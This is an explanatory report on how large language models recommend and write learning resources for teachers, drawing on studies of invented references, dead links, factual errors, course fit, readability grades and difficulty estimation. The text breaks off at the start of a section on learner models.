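# Large language models as recommenders of learning resources: poor fit, reproduced bias and instructor review

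## How does a language model choose or write a learning resource?

A learning resource is anything a learner studies from or works on, such as a text, a video, an explanation, a set of exercises or a lesson plan. Teachers choose resources to serve a learning outcome, which is a statement of what the learner should know or be able to do afterwards, such as "add two fractions with different denominators". They call a resource aligned if it teaches that outcome at a level that suits the learner, and misaligned if it doesn't. People used to do this matching themselves. Online platforms later added software that suggested the next course or exercise, and since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, teachers and students have also asked large language models for resources.

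A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. A program picks a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The developer sets the numbers by running the network over an enormous body of writing and adjusting them slightly after each poor prediction. Ahmed, Kayaduman and colleagues put the amount of writing at hundreds of terabytes in *User-centric Evaluation of GenAI Alignment and Recommendations based on Predictive Learning Analytics*. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions. This procedure does not require a list of approved worksheets or a record of what any pupil learned from one.

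Older recommenders work from records of who used what. Collaborative filtering, a standard method, finds learners with similar histories and suggests what those learners took next. It needs no description of what a course teaches, but it fails when a learner or a course has little history, a problem called cold start. Short histories are normal. *Augmenting Student Profiles and Course Attributes with Large Language Models* (Yang, Ren and colleagues) used a public dataset of 199,199 learners and 706 online courses, with an average of between three and four enrolments per learner. After the researchers dropped learners with fewer than five enrolments and courses with fewer than ten, about one learner in six remained. A language model can respond to a request about a learner with no record, because its input is the request itself.

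Suppose a teacher asks for material on fractions for a twelve-year-old who reads below grade level. The request leaves out the learning outcome (such as comparing or adding fractions), how far behind the child is in reading, what the class did last week, and whether the child is also behind in mathematics. How much of this missing information a model can make up for depends on whether it names resources from memory, ranks search results, or writes something new.

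### Naming resources from memory

A chatbot without a search tool answers using only what it learned in training. It might suggest a well-known video series, a workbook and a game, each with a sentence on why it suits a struggling reader. It generates these titles the same way as the rest of its answer. It will probably name a site correctly if thousands of web pages in its training data mention it, but for a worksheet mentioned on only two pages, it can produce a plausible title, author and web address that don't correspond to anything real.

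For the fractions request, the model has the teacher's sentence and the general patterns it learned about fractions and children. It has no catalogue to check a title against, no copy of the workbook, and no information newer than its training data. Its sentence about the workbook's suitability is also a prediction, since nobody has measured the workbook's reading level. The model is likely to invent titles, give dead links and favour the resources mentioned most often on the web.

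### Retrieving and ranking existing items

Retrieval means fetching existing documents from a catalogue or the web and giving them to the model to choose from or draw on. In a common set-up the software prepares the catalogue in advance. It runs each item's description through an embedding model, which turns a text into an embedding: a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, that places texts on similar matters close together. The teacher's request goes through the same model. The software then scores every item by the cosine of the angle between the two lists,

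sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q is the embedding of the request and d that of the item. The score is 1 when the two lists point the same way and lower as they diverge. The software takes the top twenty or so, pastes their titles and descriptions into the prompt beside the teacher's words, and adds an instruction to pick and rank the best. Chatbots with web access do something similar, with a search engine in place of the catalogue.

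The model now has real items and, if the publisher supplied one, a grade band for each. It usually still lacks the worksheets themselves and any information their descriptions omit. Yang and colleagues point out that descriptions on online learning platforms vary widely in detail and quality. If none of them gives a reading level, the model has no reliable way to account for this child's reading needs, the one thing that makes the case special. Two fractions worksheets can have similar embeddings even when one is far harder to read.

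Ahmed and colleagues saw how a model handles such gaps in a related task. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-4) the findings of 136 studies that predicted students' results from data such as activity in course software, and asked for practical recommendations for students. The model often misread or left out variables that the input named but didn't describe, and it neglected many variables when the input contained a lot of them. Two evaluators still gave the recommendations median ratings of about 4 to 4.5 for qualities such as accuracy, coherence and usefulness, but only 2 to 3 for inclusion and for engaging higher-order thinking. A reply can therefore read well and score well on general quality even when it leaves out the information about the particular learner.

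The quality of the catalogue also limits the quality of the recommendations. Bellwether (2026), an education nonprofit, reported that error-filled AI-generated material is turning up on Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace where teachers buy and sell lesson materials, so a search there can return a worksheet with errors. Retrieval guards against invented titles as long as the model keeps to the list, but the model can still recommend a real resource that is poor or off target.

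### Writing new material

A model can also write a worksheet instead of searching for one. The teacher can specify four hundred words, short sentences, a setting that won't embarrass a twelve-year-old, and six exercises with answers. This is useful because easy-to-read pages on fractions are often written for younger children.

Here the model has only the request and its training. Unless the teacher includes them, it lacks the curriculum, the method the class uses (such as number lines or fraction bars) and the child's past mistakes, so it writes a typical lesson for a typical pupil. The request is about reading, but the model could easily simplify the mathematics as well as the sentences.

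General-purpose chatbots often lack instructional context, according to *What's Out There?* (Circi, Abeysinghe and colleagues, 2026), a scan of teacher tools by the American Institutes for Research. Their answers can be technically correct and still miss the learning objective, grade level or state standard. Companies promise that education-specific tools, such as MagicSchool and Khanmigo, will close this gap. Even then, a well-made reading passage may not fit the course's sequence and pacing, according to *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a brief from EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews American school curricula. Generated resources may also have wrong answers in the key or teach the material generically.

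### How do language models compare with older recommenders?

Researchers have compared the two kinds of system directly on one task, course choice. Ma, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Course Recommendation Tasks*, used records covering 4,216 courses on XuetangX, a large Chinese platform. Each system received a student's past courses and had to list what the student would take next. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o worked from a prompt alone. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 and GPT-2, that is, continued their training on students' enrolment histories. The table gives the hit rate for lists of five, which is the percentage of students who went on to take at least one of the suggested courses. The right-hand column covers the quarter of students with the least history.

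| Recommender | All students | Little history |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Similar students' choices (user-based collaborative filtering) | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Most popular courses | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| KEAM (neural network using course concepts) | 13.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 21.7 | 13.6 |

Prompting alone did barely better than chance, and a list of the most popular courses scored about twenty times higher. GPT-4 Turbo also tended to recommend the same courses repeatedly, and its lists of five drew on only about 1% of the catalogue. When little history was available, GPT-4o did better than collaborative filtering but still worse than recommending the most popular courses. Fine-tuning produced very different results.

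I would not carry the poor prompt-only figures over to today's chatbots, however.

Both prompted models are several generations old. The team also identified courses in the prompt by ID number only, to save space and prevent invented courses. This removed most of the text that a language model works from. The measure is limited too, because a hit means that a student enrolled in a course, and students can enrol in courses that teach them little.

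Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini write a profile of each student from past courses (goals, interests, background knowledge, preferred difficulty) and a short description of each course with a difficulty score from 1 to 7. They turned these texts into embeddings and fed them to a conventional recommender. With lists of five courses, the hit rate was 43.9%, compared with 37.8% for the best older system. The lead was smaller for students with five or fewer past enrolments (36.1% against 34.0%), perhaps because a short history gives the model little to build a profile from. The profiles are guesses. The sample in the paper lists the student as male, based on a course history.

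### Who sees the output first?

The same model can be used in teacher-first and student-facing tools. In a teacher-first tool, the fractions worksheet appears on the teacher's screen, and the teacher can correct it, reject it or ask the model again before the child gets it. In a student-facing tool, the child works with the software directly. The software may write a new reading passage on demand, explain a mistake in a chat, or predict which skill is weak and change the difficulty of the next problem. No teacher sees the output before the child does, so any check has to happen before the product reaches the classroom or after the child has used it. EdReports found that some products combine both approaches, which makes it harder to tell where a teacher is supposed to step in.

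AI software for teachers is more common in American schools than AI software for students. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a spring poll of 545 teachers, 44% said their school provided AI software for teachers and 21% said it provided AI software for students. Those figures exclude the tutoring and writing tools that children use on their own. EdReports notes that such tools are often free and often follow no particular curriculum or state standard.

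### How many teachers use these tools?

AI use among American teachers jumped in 2025 and then levelled off. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports that EdWeek Research Center surveys put it at 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. In November 2026 the centre found that use had held steady over the past year, according to *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026). Gallup found similar rates. *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* (Ash) gives six in ten teachers for the 2024–25 school year, and *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) gives 59% of school educators for last year.

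Surveys differ on how many teachers use AI. Gallup's figure for the 2024–25 school year was six in ten, but the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, found that 85% of teachers used AI that year, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). The difference most likely comes from how the pollsters sampled teachers and worded the question. The OECD (2026) reports that 37% of lower secondary teachers across its international survey used AI for their job in 2024, while Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that a majority in England used it weekly by autumn 2025.

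Teachers use AI mainly to make resources. In the Ipsos poll, 62% of teachers had used AI for their work, and 69% of those users (about 43% of all teachers) had used it for study guides, quizzes or classroom materials. About 40% of users, or a quarter of all teachers, had used it to make learning plans for students at different skill levels, as in the fractions request. Most use is light. In an average week, 44% of teachers did not use AI for planning or administrative work at all, and 8% used it for that work on all five days. EdPrepLab's *What K-12 Educators Are Actually Prompting AI* describes a study of more than 150,000 prompts that over 4,400 teachers wrote on one platform in October 2024. The most common tasks were creating teaching materials and matching content to academic standards, and most teachers relied on one AI assistant and did not use the specialised tools.

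### What evidence do providers offer?

For its September 2026 brief, EdReports catalogued the AI features of ten providers of school curricula and education software, and the public claims about those features. The providers were four of the largest publishers, three mid-sized publishers and three digital-first companies. Only one cited third-party evidence on student outcomes for its AI tool. Two named an independent evaluator of the AI feature, but one of those evaluations was a certification for bias and transparency, which does not measure learning. Several companies cited research on the older product, often from before the AI feature existed. All ten said in some form that AI supports teachers and does not replace them, but EdReports could not establish that all had built in a check to ensure this.

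Ten hand-picked companies cannot represent a whole market, and EdReports read only public material and tested no products, so it would have missed unpublished evaluations. Sara Kloek of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade body, told Apfel, in *Study*, that for some vendors the research "just may not be there yet". But Circi and colleagues had three experts code each tool in their own scan, and they also found no independent evidence of efficacy for most of the tools.

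Schools may not know that they have AI to evaluate. Matt Moyer, a primary school principal in Pennsylvania, told Apfel that some tools his school already used contained AI that nobody had mentioned. Schools also have less outside help with evaluation. Common Sense Media, which had rated more than 2,800 education products for their learning potential, paused those reviews in January 2026 to focus on assessing AI products for risks to children.

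## Are the recommended resources real and accurate?

A teacher who asks a model for a fractions workbook can run into four separate faults. The workbook may not exist. If it does, the link may be dead or open a different page. If the link works, the workbook may lack the number lines or short sentences that the model described. And if the model writes a worksheet itself, an explanation or an answer in the key may be wrong. A fabrication, which many researchers call a hallucination, is a resource, reference or fact that a model presents as real but that does not exist or is false. Fixing one fault often leaves the others in place. For example, replacing a dead link does not correct a wrong answer in the key.

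### Why do models make things up?

All four faults can come from the way a model predicts likely text. For instance, if few web pages mention a workbook, the model can attach a real author to a made-up title. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of language models in education, calls errors that merge several facts in this way "amalgamated" hallucinations.

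Web addresses follow patterns (site, subject, grade, title), so a model can write a plausible address for a page that never existed, or repeat the address of a page that has disappeared since training. Its description of a resource it hasn't read is also a guess. In a worked solution, one wrong number early on carries through to the answer key.

*Why language models hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, proves that the standard training objective leads to errors even when the training text contains none. The argument compares writing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Writing is in a sense harder, because a model that produces only valid answers must in effect have ruled out the invalid ones. If a worksheet appears once or never in the training text, the model has little basis for ruling out a wrong author.

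Under the proof, a model could still avoid errors by always replying "I don't know". But developers have had a reason to avoid such replies. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, points out that major tests gave credit for right answers and did not penalize wrong ones, which rewards a model for attempting every question.

### How often do models invent references?

Most large studies examine academic references, because these are easy to check against public databases of papers. Early rates of invented references were high. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely invented, as cited by Naser (2026) in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*.

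Naser's own audit covered ten newer models that answered without a search tool. They produced 69,557 references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program compared each reference with three databases and scored the match from 0 to 100, with most of the weight on the title. With a pass mark of 80, failure rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a pass mark of 65, they ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%.

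The pass mark matters so much because most of the references that failed resembled real papers. About 58% were probably real papers with some details wrong, and another 31% were garbled versions of real titles. Only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. Across all ten models, 42% of references failed the strict test and 17% failed the looser one. The 17% figure is the better estimate of how many papers did not exist, because when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between the two marks, it found 71 of them. A teacher can often find a real resource from a slightly wrong title, though it takes time.

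Specialists also miss completely invented references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes Ansari's analysis of 100 false citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these citations, 66% were completely invented. This share is far higher than Naser's 6%, probably because Ansari started from known fabrications while Naser counted every failed match.

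Some of Naser's other results suggest when teachers should be most careful. The models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for any, so the request itself triggers the problem. All ten models did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones. They also failed more often in structural engineering (50%) than in AI (27%), which the open web covers much more. Recommendations for a vocational course or a unit on local history may therefore fail more often than those for fractions.

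Newer models were not always better. The failure rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o mini to 11.4% for GPT-5 mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Several of the ten models were small, cheap versions, and developers have since released stronger models, so these rates are a poor guide to the best current chatbots.

### Do the links open?

Search tools reduce the need to answer from memory, but they have not eliminated bad links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links that ten systems gave in response to research questions. A program tried to open each link and, if that failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed, and if there was none, the team classed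 the address as probably invented. The table shows six of the systems. "Deep research" systems run many searches and write a long report.

| System | Links tested | Did not open (%) | Probably never existed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
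| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 |

The last two columns suggest that the links failed for different reasons. None of GPT-4o's failed links had an archived copy, which suggests that the model made up those addresses instead of copying them from search results. Most of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research system had once worked, so its search index was probably out of date. Gemini's deep research system had the worst record even though it gave about 113 links per question, so a long list of sources was not a sign of quality.

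The same team ran a larger test on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 168,021 links across 32 academic and professional fields. About 8% did not open. The rate was lowest for Gemini (4.2%) and highest for Claude (9.4%).

These figures apply only roughly to teaching. The questions were not requests for classroom material, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. A worksheet on one teacher's website may never have been archived, and if the page has since disappeared, the method would wrongly count it as invented. The method also counts any page that loads normally as a working link, so it would not catch a link to the wrong worksheet.

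### What does retrieval repair?

Retrieval can rule out invented resources completely if the software, rather than the model, supplies each title and address. For example, the model might pick item 14 from a catalogue, and the software would then print the title and address stored for that item. Many chatbots instead read search results and write the whole reply themselves, including the addresses. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers allow a model to give only addresses it has visited. Even then, a page can disappear after the search engine has indexed it.

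Lin, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons*, used retrieval to create lessons for new online tutors of middle school mathematics, on topics such as how to encourage students to ask for help. A lesson designer found research articles on each topic, and the team included them in the prompt for GPT-4o. The model wrote five lessons on each of three topics, and two experienced tutors rated each lesson on 17 criteria. The closing section matched the learning outcomes in all 15 lessons, but its references were authentic in only one. The model cited works that did not exist even though the articles in its prompt contained genuine references.

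Lin and colleagues credit retrieval with making the content more relevant, but they didn't produce any lessons without the articles, so the study can't show how much retrieval helped. The raters also passed or failed each lesson as a whole, so their ratings don't show what share of the references was false. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. But a better model would only partly fix the problem of letting the model write the reference list. A program could have copied the list from the articles' records.

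None of the 17 criteria covered whether a genuine article supported the sentence that cited it. Systems that retrieve sources often fail on this point too. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. They also cite a 2026 test of deep research systems, DRACO, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two tests use different measures, so they don't show a trend.

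In the fractions request, the teacher asked for easy reading, so the model may add that a workbook uses simple sentences even though nothing in the catalogue entry confirms it.

### How often is the content itself wrong?

When a model writes a worksheet, there may be no title to look up or link to open. EdReports' warning about wrong answers in the key applies here, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. OpenAI has measured factual errors in real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing enabled. For GPT-4o, 12.9% of factual claims were incorrect, and 20.6% of replies contained at least one major error. For the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. Reasoning alone does not explain the improvement, since o3, an earlier model that also reasons first, made errors about as often as GPT-4o.

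At a rate of 4.5%, a lesson with forty factual statements would contain about two false ones. Errors are probably less common on fractions than on the average ChatGPT question, because the training text covers fractions thoroughly. Specialised material is riskier. Some errors are also not in any single statement. A circuit problem can read well but describe a circuit that breaks the laws of physics, and a lesson plan can distort history even when every date is correct.

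### How often do models guess when they do not know?

Current models differ enormously in what they do at the edge of their knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis now runs an updated version with questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

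wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 59% means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and a partial answer or no answer to the rest. It does not mean that 59% of all the model's answers are wrong.

In the autumn of 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's newest models guessed far more often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

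A model can answer more questions correctly than its rivals and still give more false answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share on the list that Artificial Analysis published before GPT-6.2 came out. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, and it gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. That works out at roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. A teacher who can't check every title would be better off with a model that behaves like Carbon, although it would more often reply that it doesn't know.

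The test measures recall on difficult questions, so it does not predict how often a chatbot will invent a fractions workbook, especially if the chatbot can search the web.

### Which checks can a machine do?

Checking that a link opens takes little effort. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line tool to do it and let three models use it to correct their own answers to 435 questions. Before the correction, between 4.9% and 16.0% of the models' links failed. Afterwards, the tool classed 0.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links as dead or probably invented, 0.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 2.4% of GPT-5.1's. It could not classify another 10% to 20%, often because a site blocks automated visits or charges for access. When the team opened 600 of these unclassified links in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

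How well the repair works also depends on the model. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, in some cases for 14 rounds. Ordinary software that deletes every failed link would avoid this.

A program can also look up a title and author in a library catalogue or a database of papers, as Naser did, and pass near matches to a person. Where no catalogue exists, agreement between models is a rough substitute. Naser found a match for only 16.5% of the titles that just one model gave, but for 95.6% of those that at least three models gave. However, models agree most readily on famous works, so this filter would probably reject a good worksheet that few websites mention.

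If a model quotes a resource, software can fetch the text and search for the exact words. This doesn't work for paraphrases, and a video needs a transcript first. Checking whether the passage supports the model's claim is harder to automate. Rao and colleagues mention a tool called SemanticCite that classified such support with 84% accuracy.

The remaining checks need someone who knows the subject. A calculator can confirm that 5/6 is the correct answer for 1/2 + 1/3, but a person has to check the explanation above the answer key. It may leave out the step of converting the numerators, so that pupils change both denominators to 6, add the original numerators and get 2/6.

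## Do the resources fit the course and the learner?

A worksheet can exist, have a working link and contain no errors, yet still be unsuitable for the class or the pupil. It may teach pupils to compare fractions when the class is learning to add them, or it may teach addition in sentences too difficult for the twelve-year-old in the fractions request. Researchers judge fit to a course by asking experts whether a resource covers the intended learning outcomes. Fit to a learner is harder to judge because it depends on how well the child reads, what the child already knows and perhaps what the child enjoys.

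### How can software measure fit to a course?

Molavi, Moein and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings could do part of the experts' job. They chose 53 topics in eight areas of adult learning, including Python programming, first aid and time management. They searched YouTube for each topic's title and collected the top 20 results, limited to English videos with subtitles. Two experts per topic, each with at least five years of relevant teaching experience, then accepted or rejected the videos. They rejected a video if it was irrelevant, missed a learning outcome or covered other topics.

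The team did not always have a teacher's list of outcomes, so it used the transcript of an accepted video instead. This imitates a teacher who has found one good resource and wants more like it. The software ranked the other videos by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the accepted video's embedding. If a transcript was too long for the embedding model, the software split it into pieces and averaged their embeddings.

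To score a ranking, the researchers looked at every pair made up of one accepted and one rejected video:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in which the accepted video ranks higher) / (all accepted–rejected pairs).

Suppose a ranking runs accepted, rejected, accepted, rejected. It contains four pairs of one accepted and one rejected video. The first accepted video ranks above both rejected ones and the second ranks above only the last, so three of the four pairs are in the correct order and the score is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5. The formula ignores pairs of two accepted videos, so the score doesn't measure whether the better one comes first.

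The table shows the results for some of the models, along with the share of the top three videos that the experts had accepted.

| Ranking method | Pairwise accuracy | Accepted videos in top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage (voyage-large-2-instruct) | 0.79 | 68 |
| Google (gemini-1.0) | 0.75 | 60 |
| OpenAI (text-embedding-3-large) | 0.73 | 62 |
| BAAI (bge-small, open source) | 0.71 | 57 |
| DistilBERT (an older model) | 0.60 | 44 |
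| YouTube's own order | 0.59 | 55 |

Voyage performed best, although its lead over Google's model was not statistically significant. The experts had still rejected about one in three of the videos that Voyage ranked highest.

The comparison with YouTube favors the embedding models, because they started from a video that experts had already approved, while YouTube had only a topic title and was not designed to serve one course's outcomes. DistilBERT is a fairer comparison. It started from the same approved video but scored only 0.60, so the newer embedding models do seem to capture something about content that the older one missed.

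### Do generated texts cover the outcomes?

Molavi and colleagues then evaluated material written by language models. The experts listed the outcomes they would teach for 22 topics in Python programming and machine learning. Six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2, wrote two texts on each topic, 264 in all. One was a brief version for learners who want little detail, and the other was for people with cognitive impairments, with short sentences, step-by-step explanations and practical examples. The experts accepted a text only if both found it suitable, and their criteria included full coverage of the outcomes, no errors and no unrelated material.

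The experts accepted 59 of the 132 brief texts (45%) and 66 of the 132 texts for learners with cognitive impairments (50%). Every model had some texts accepted and some rejected. Molavi and colleagues suggest that models may overlook some outcomes when they adapt a text to a learner's needs. This is plausible, especially for the brief texts, because a short text has to leave something out. But the acceptance rates don't show how much harm the adaptation did, because the models wrote no ordinary versions for comparison and the experts could also reject a text for an error or a digression. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would face the same conflict between brevity and coverage.

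When Voyage ranked the generated texts against an accepted video, its pairwise accuracy was 0.83. A teacher could use such a ranking to decide which texts to read first, but a high score does not show that a text is correct. Two pages on adding 1/2 and 1/3 could be identical except that one ends with 5/6 and the other with 2/6. Their embeddings would be very close, so both would score well against a good lesson on adding fractions. If the reference lesson itself contains a mistake, a page that repeats the mistake will not score lower for it. Similarity of topic also does not show whether a lesson makes pupils think or only has them copy a procedure.

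### Do learners do better with the top-ranked texts?

The same team also tested the ranking on learners, which few studies of this kind do. Using the brief texts on 12 of the topics, it gave each of 360 adults one text that Voyage had ranked first, second or third. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and none had a background in programming or IT. Each studied the text for ten minutes and then answered one multiple-choice question.

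The researchers ordered all 360 scores from lowest to highest and compared each group's average position. The average was 203.0 for the top-ranked texts, 180.5 for the second-ranked and 158.0 for the third-ranked. If each answer was scored as either right or wrong, the top group gave 30 more correct answers than the bottom group, a gap of 25 percentage points with 120 people in each group. According to the test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was less than one in a thousand.

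The differences between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for three comparisons, since each had a p-value of 0.049 and the corrected threshold was 0.017. So the experiment supports choosing the first text over the third, but it doesn't establish that the first is better than the second.

A single question after ten minutes is also weak evidence of lasting understanding. The experts wrote each question about the topic's key concepts, and a text that resembles an approved lesson is more likely to mention the concept being tested. The 120 people in each group read only 12 different texts between them, so two or three unusually poor texts could account for much of the gap. Most participants had university degrees, so it is unclear whether a ranking like this would help a twelve-year-old with fractions.

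### What does a readability grade measure?

For a child who struggles with reading, a teacher might ask a chatbot for "a grade 4 reading level". Software often checks such a request with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, a formula from 1975. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) describes its two ingredients, average sentence length and syllables per word, which the formula converts into an American school grade:

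grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

A passage of 100 words and 150 syllables in five sentences has a grade of 9.9. Its twenty words per sentence contribute 7.8, its 1.5 syllables per word contribute 17.7, and the formula subtracts 15.59. If full stops replace five commas, the same words form ten sentences. The sentence term falls to 3.9 and the grade to 6.0, so changing only the punctuation lowers the grade by almost four school years.

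A model that has to lower a text's reading grade can do so by splitting sentences. This sometimes helps a weak reader. But if the model drops a "because" or a "so", the reader has to work out how the steps connect, and the text becomes harder to follow even though its reading grade is lower.

The formula also doesn't account for what the words mean. "Why does a minus times a minus make a plus?" scores at grade 2.5, though many adults can't answer it. A six-year-old would understand "Yesterday my grandmother bought strawberries at the supermarket", but it scores at 12.6 because it has several long words. Averages over a longer text are less erratic but still don't reflect meaning, so a fractions worksheet that scores at grade 4 may assume that the pupil knows what an equivalent fraction is.

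*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) cites three studies that found Flesch–Kincaid scores unreliable as a measure of a text's complexity. The scores are still useful as a warning, since a worksheet meant for a struggling reader probably has a problem if it scores at grade 11.

### Can models write at a requested level?

Models usually move a text in the right direction but often miss the target. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds this pattern repeatedly. It also finds that the rewriting often changes the meaning, which is more worrying. A teacher who asks for an easier version of a correct worksheet therefore needs to check the mathematics again.

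*RephQA* (2025) tested four fairly small open models on public-health questions, with target grades of 6, 9, 12 and 15. The models tended to write text that was easier than requested. They also had trouble judging the level of finished answers, leaning towards the lower labels when asked to choose between elementary, middle school, high school and college. If a model misjudges the level of a text, asking it to check the level of its own worksheet won't help much.

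Panigrahi and August tested larger models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 98 scientific questions. They asked each model for five versions of an answer, written for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher, and checked whether the versions became more complex with each step up in expertise. They measured jargon as the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar English words and had GPT-4.1 count the separate facts.

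The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used more jargon at each of the four steps for only 46% of the questions. The number of facts rose at every step for 33%. Length was much easier to control. DeepSeek-V3.1 made its answers longer at every step for 99% of the questions. But a longer answer is not necessarily harder, because a model may add words to explain something simply.

The test is strict because one step in the wrong direction fails the whole set. Some of the levels are also hard to tell apart. An answer for a senior researcher may not need more jargon than one for a postdoctoral researcher, and at that step Claude raised the jargon for only 55% of the questions. The models did better at the lower levels. But the overall finding held when Panigrahi and August used labels running from child to expert, which are closer to what a school needs. A teacher who asks for three versions of a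 worksheet should at least compare them before assuming the "easy" one is easier.

The choice of model can matter more than the wording of the request. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) found Flesch–Kincaid reading grades from 7.6 to 21.0 in high-school physics plans. ChatGPT and Gemini averaged about 11, and Claude wrote the densest text. Changing the prompt template made little difference. A high reading grade does less harm in a lesson plan than on a worksheet because teachers are the plan's main readers, but any passage a teacher copies out for pupils will be just as hard to read.

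One remedy is to have software measure the readability of each draft and the model revise it until it reaches the target. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* takes this approach with two safeguards. The target combines several readability measures, so the model can't reach it just by adding full stops. A separate check compares the content with the original, so the model can't make a text easier by deleting the hard parts.

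### Can models judge how hard a question is?

A teacher choosing exercises wants questions that the pupil can nearly do. Publishers normally measure a question's difficulty by trying it on many students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 models could estimate difficulty without such a trial. The questions came from the American medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT (the American college admission test). All of them had difficulty ratings from real test-takers, and the models were given the correct answers.

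The researchers compared each model's ordering with the real one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.28. The models did best on SAT mathematics (0.41) and worst on the medical questions (0.13).

More capable models were not reliably better at estimating question difficulty. GPT-4.1 had the highest average score, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34. On SAT mathematics, GPT-5 scored 0.25, below the 0.40 of GPT-3.5, which is much worse at mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this to a curse of knowledge, in which a model that can easily answer a question is poor at predicting where a student would get stuck. The advanced models' estimates clustered at the easy end of the scale, so they overestimated what students could do.

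Telling a model to imagine a single type of student, such as a weak one, had erratic effects in this study. Averaging a model's estimates over several roles worked better, raising GPT-5 from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1 from 0.44 to 0.51, but the resulting order would still put many hard questions before easier ones. The researchers tested no models from 2026, and they described each student with only a brief label, such as "low-proficiency student". A teacher who describes a pupil's actual mistakes might get better estimates. Still, the results give a reason to distrust labels such as "easy" and "challenging" on a generated worksheet until some pupils have tried it.

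### Can models track what a learner knows?

The fractions request includes the child's reading level, which is below grade level, but no information about the child's mathematics. A human tutor would find out what mathematics the child knows by watching the child work. Tutoring software has long done something similar by keeping a learner model, an estimate of which skills a pupil has mastered, and updating it after each answer.

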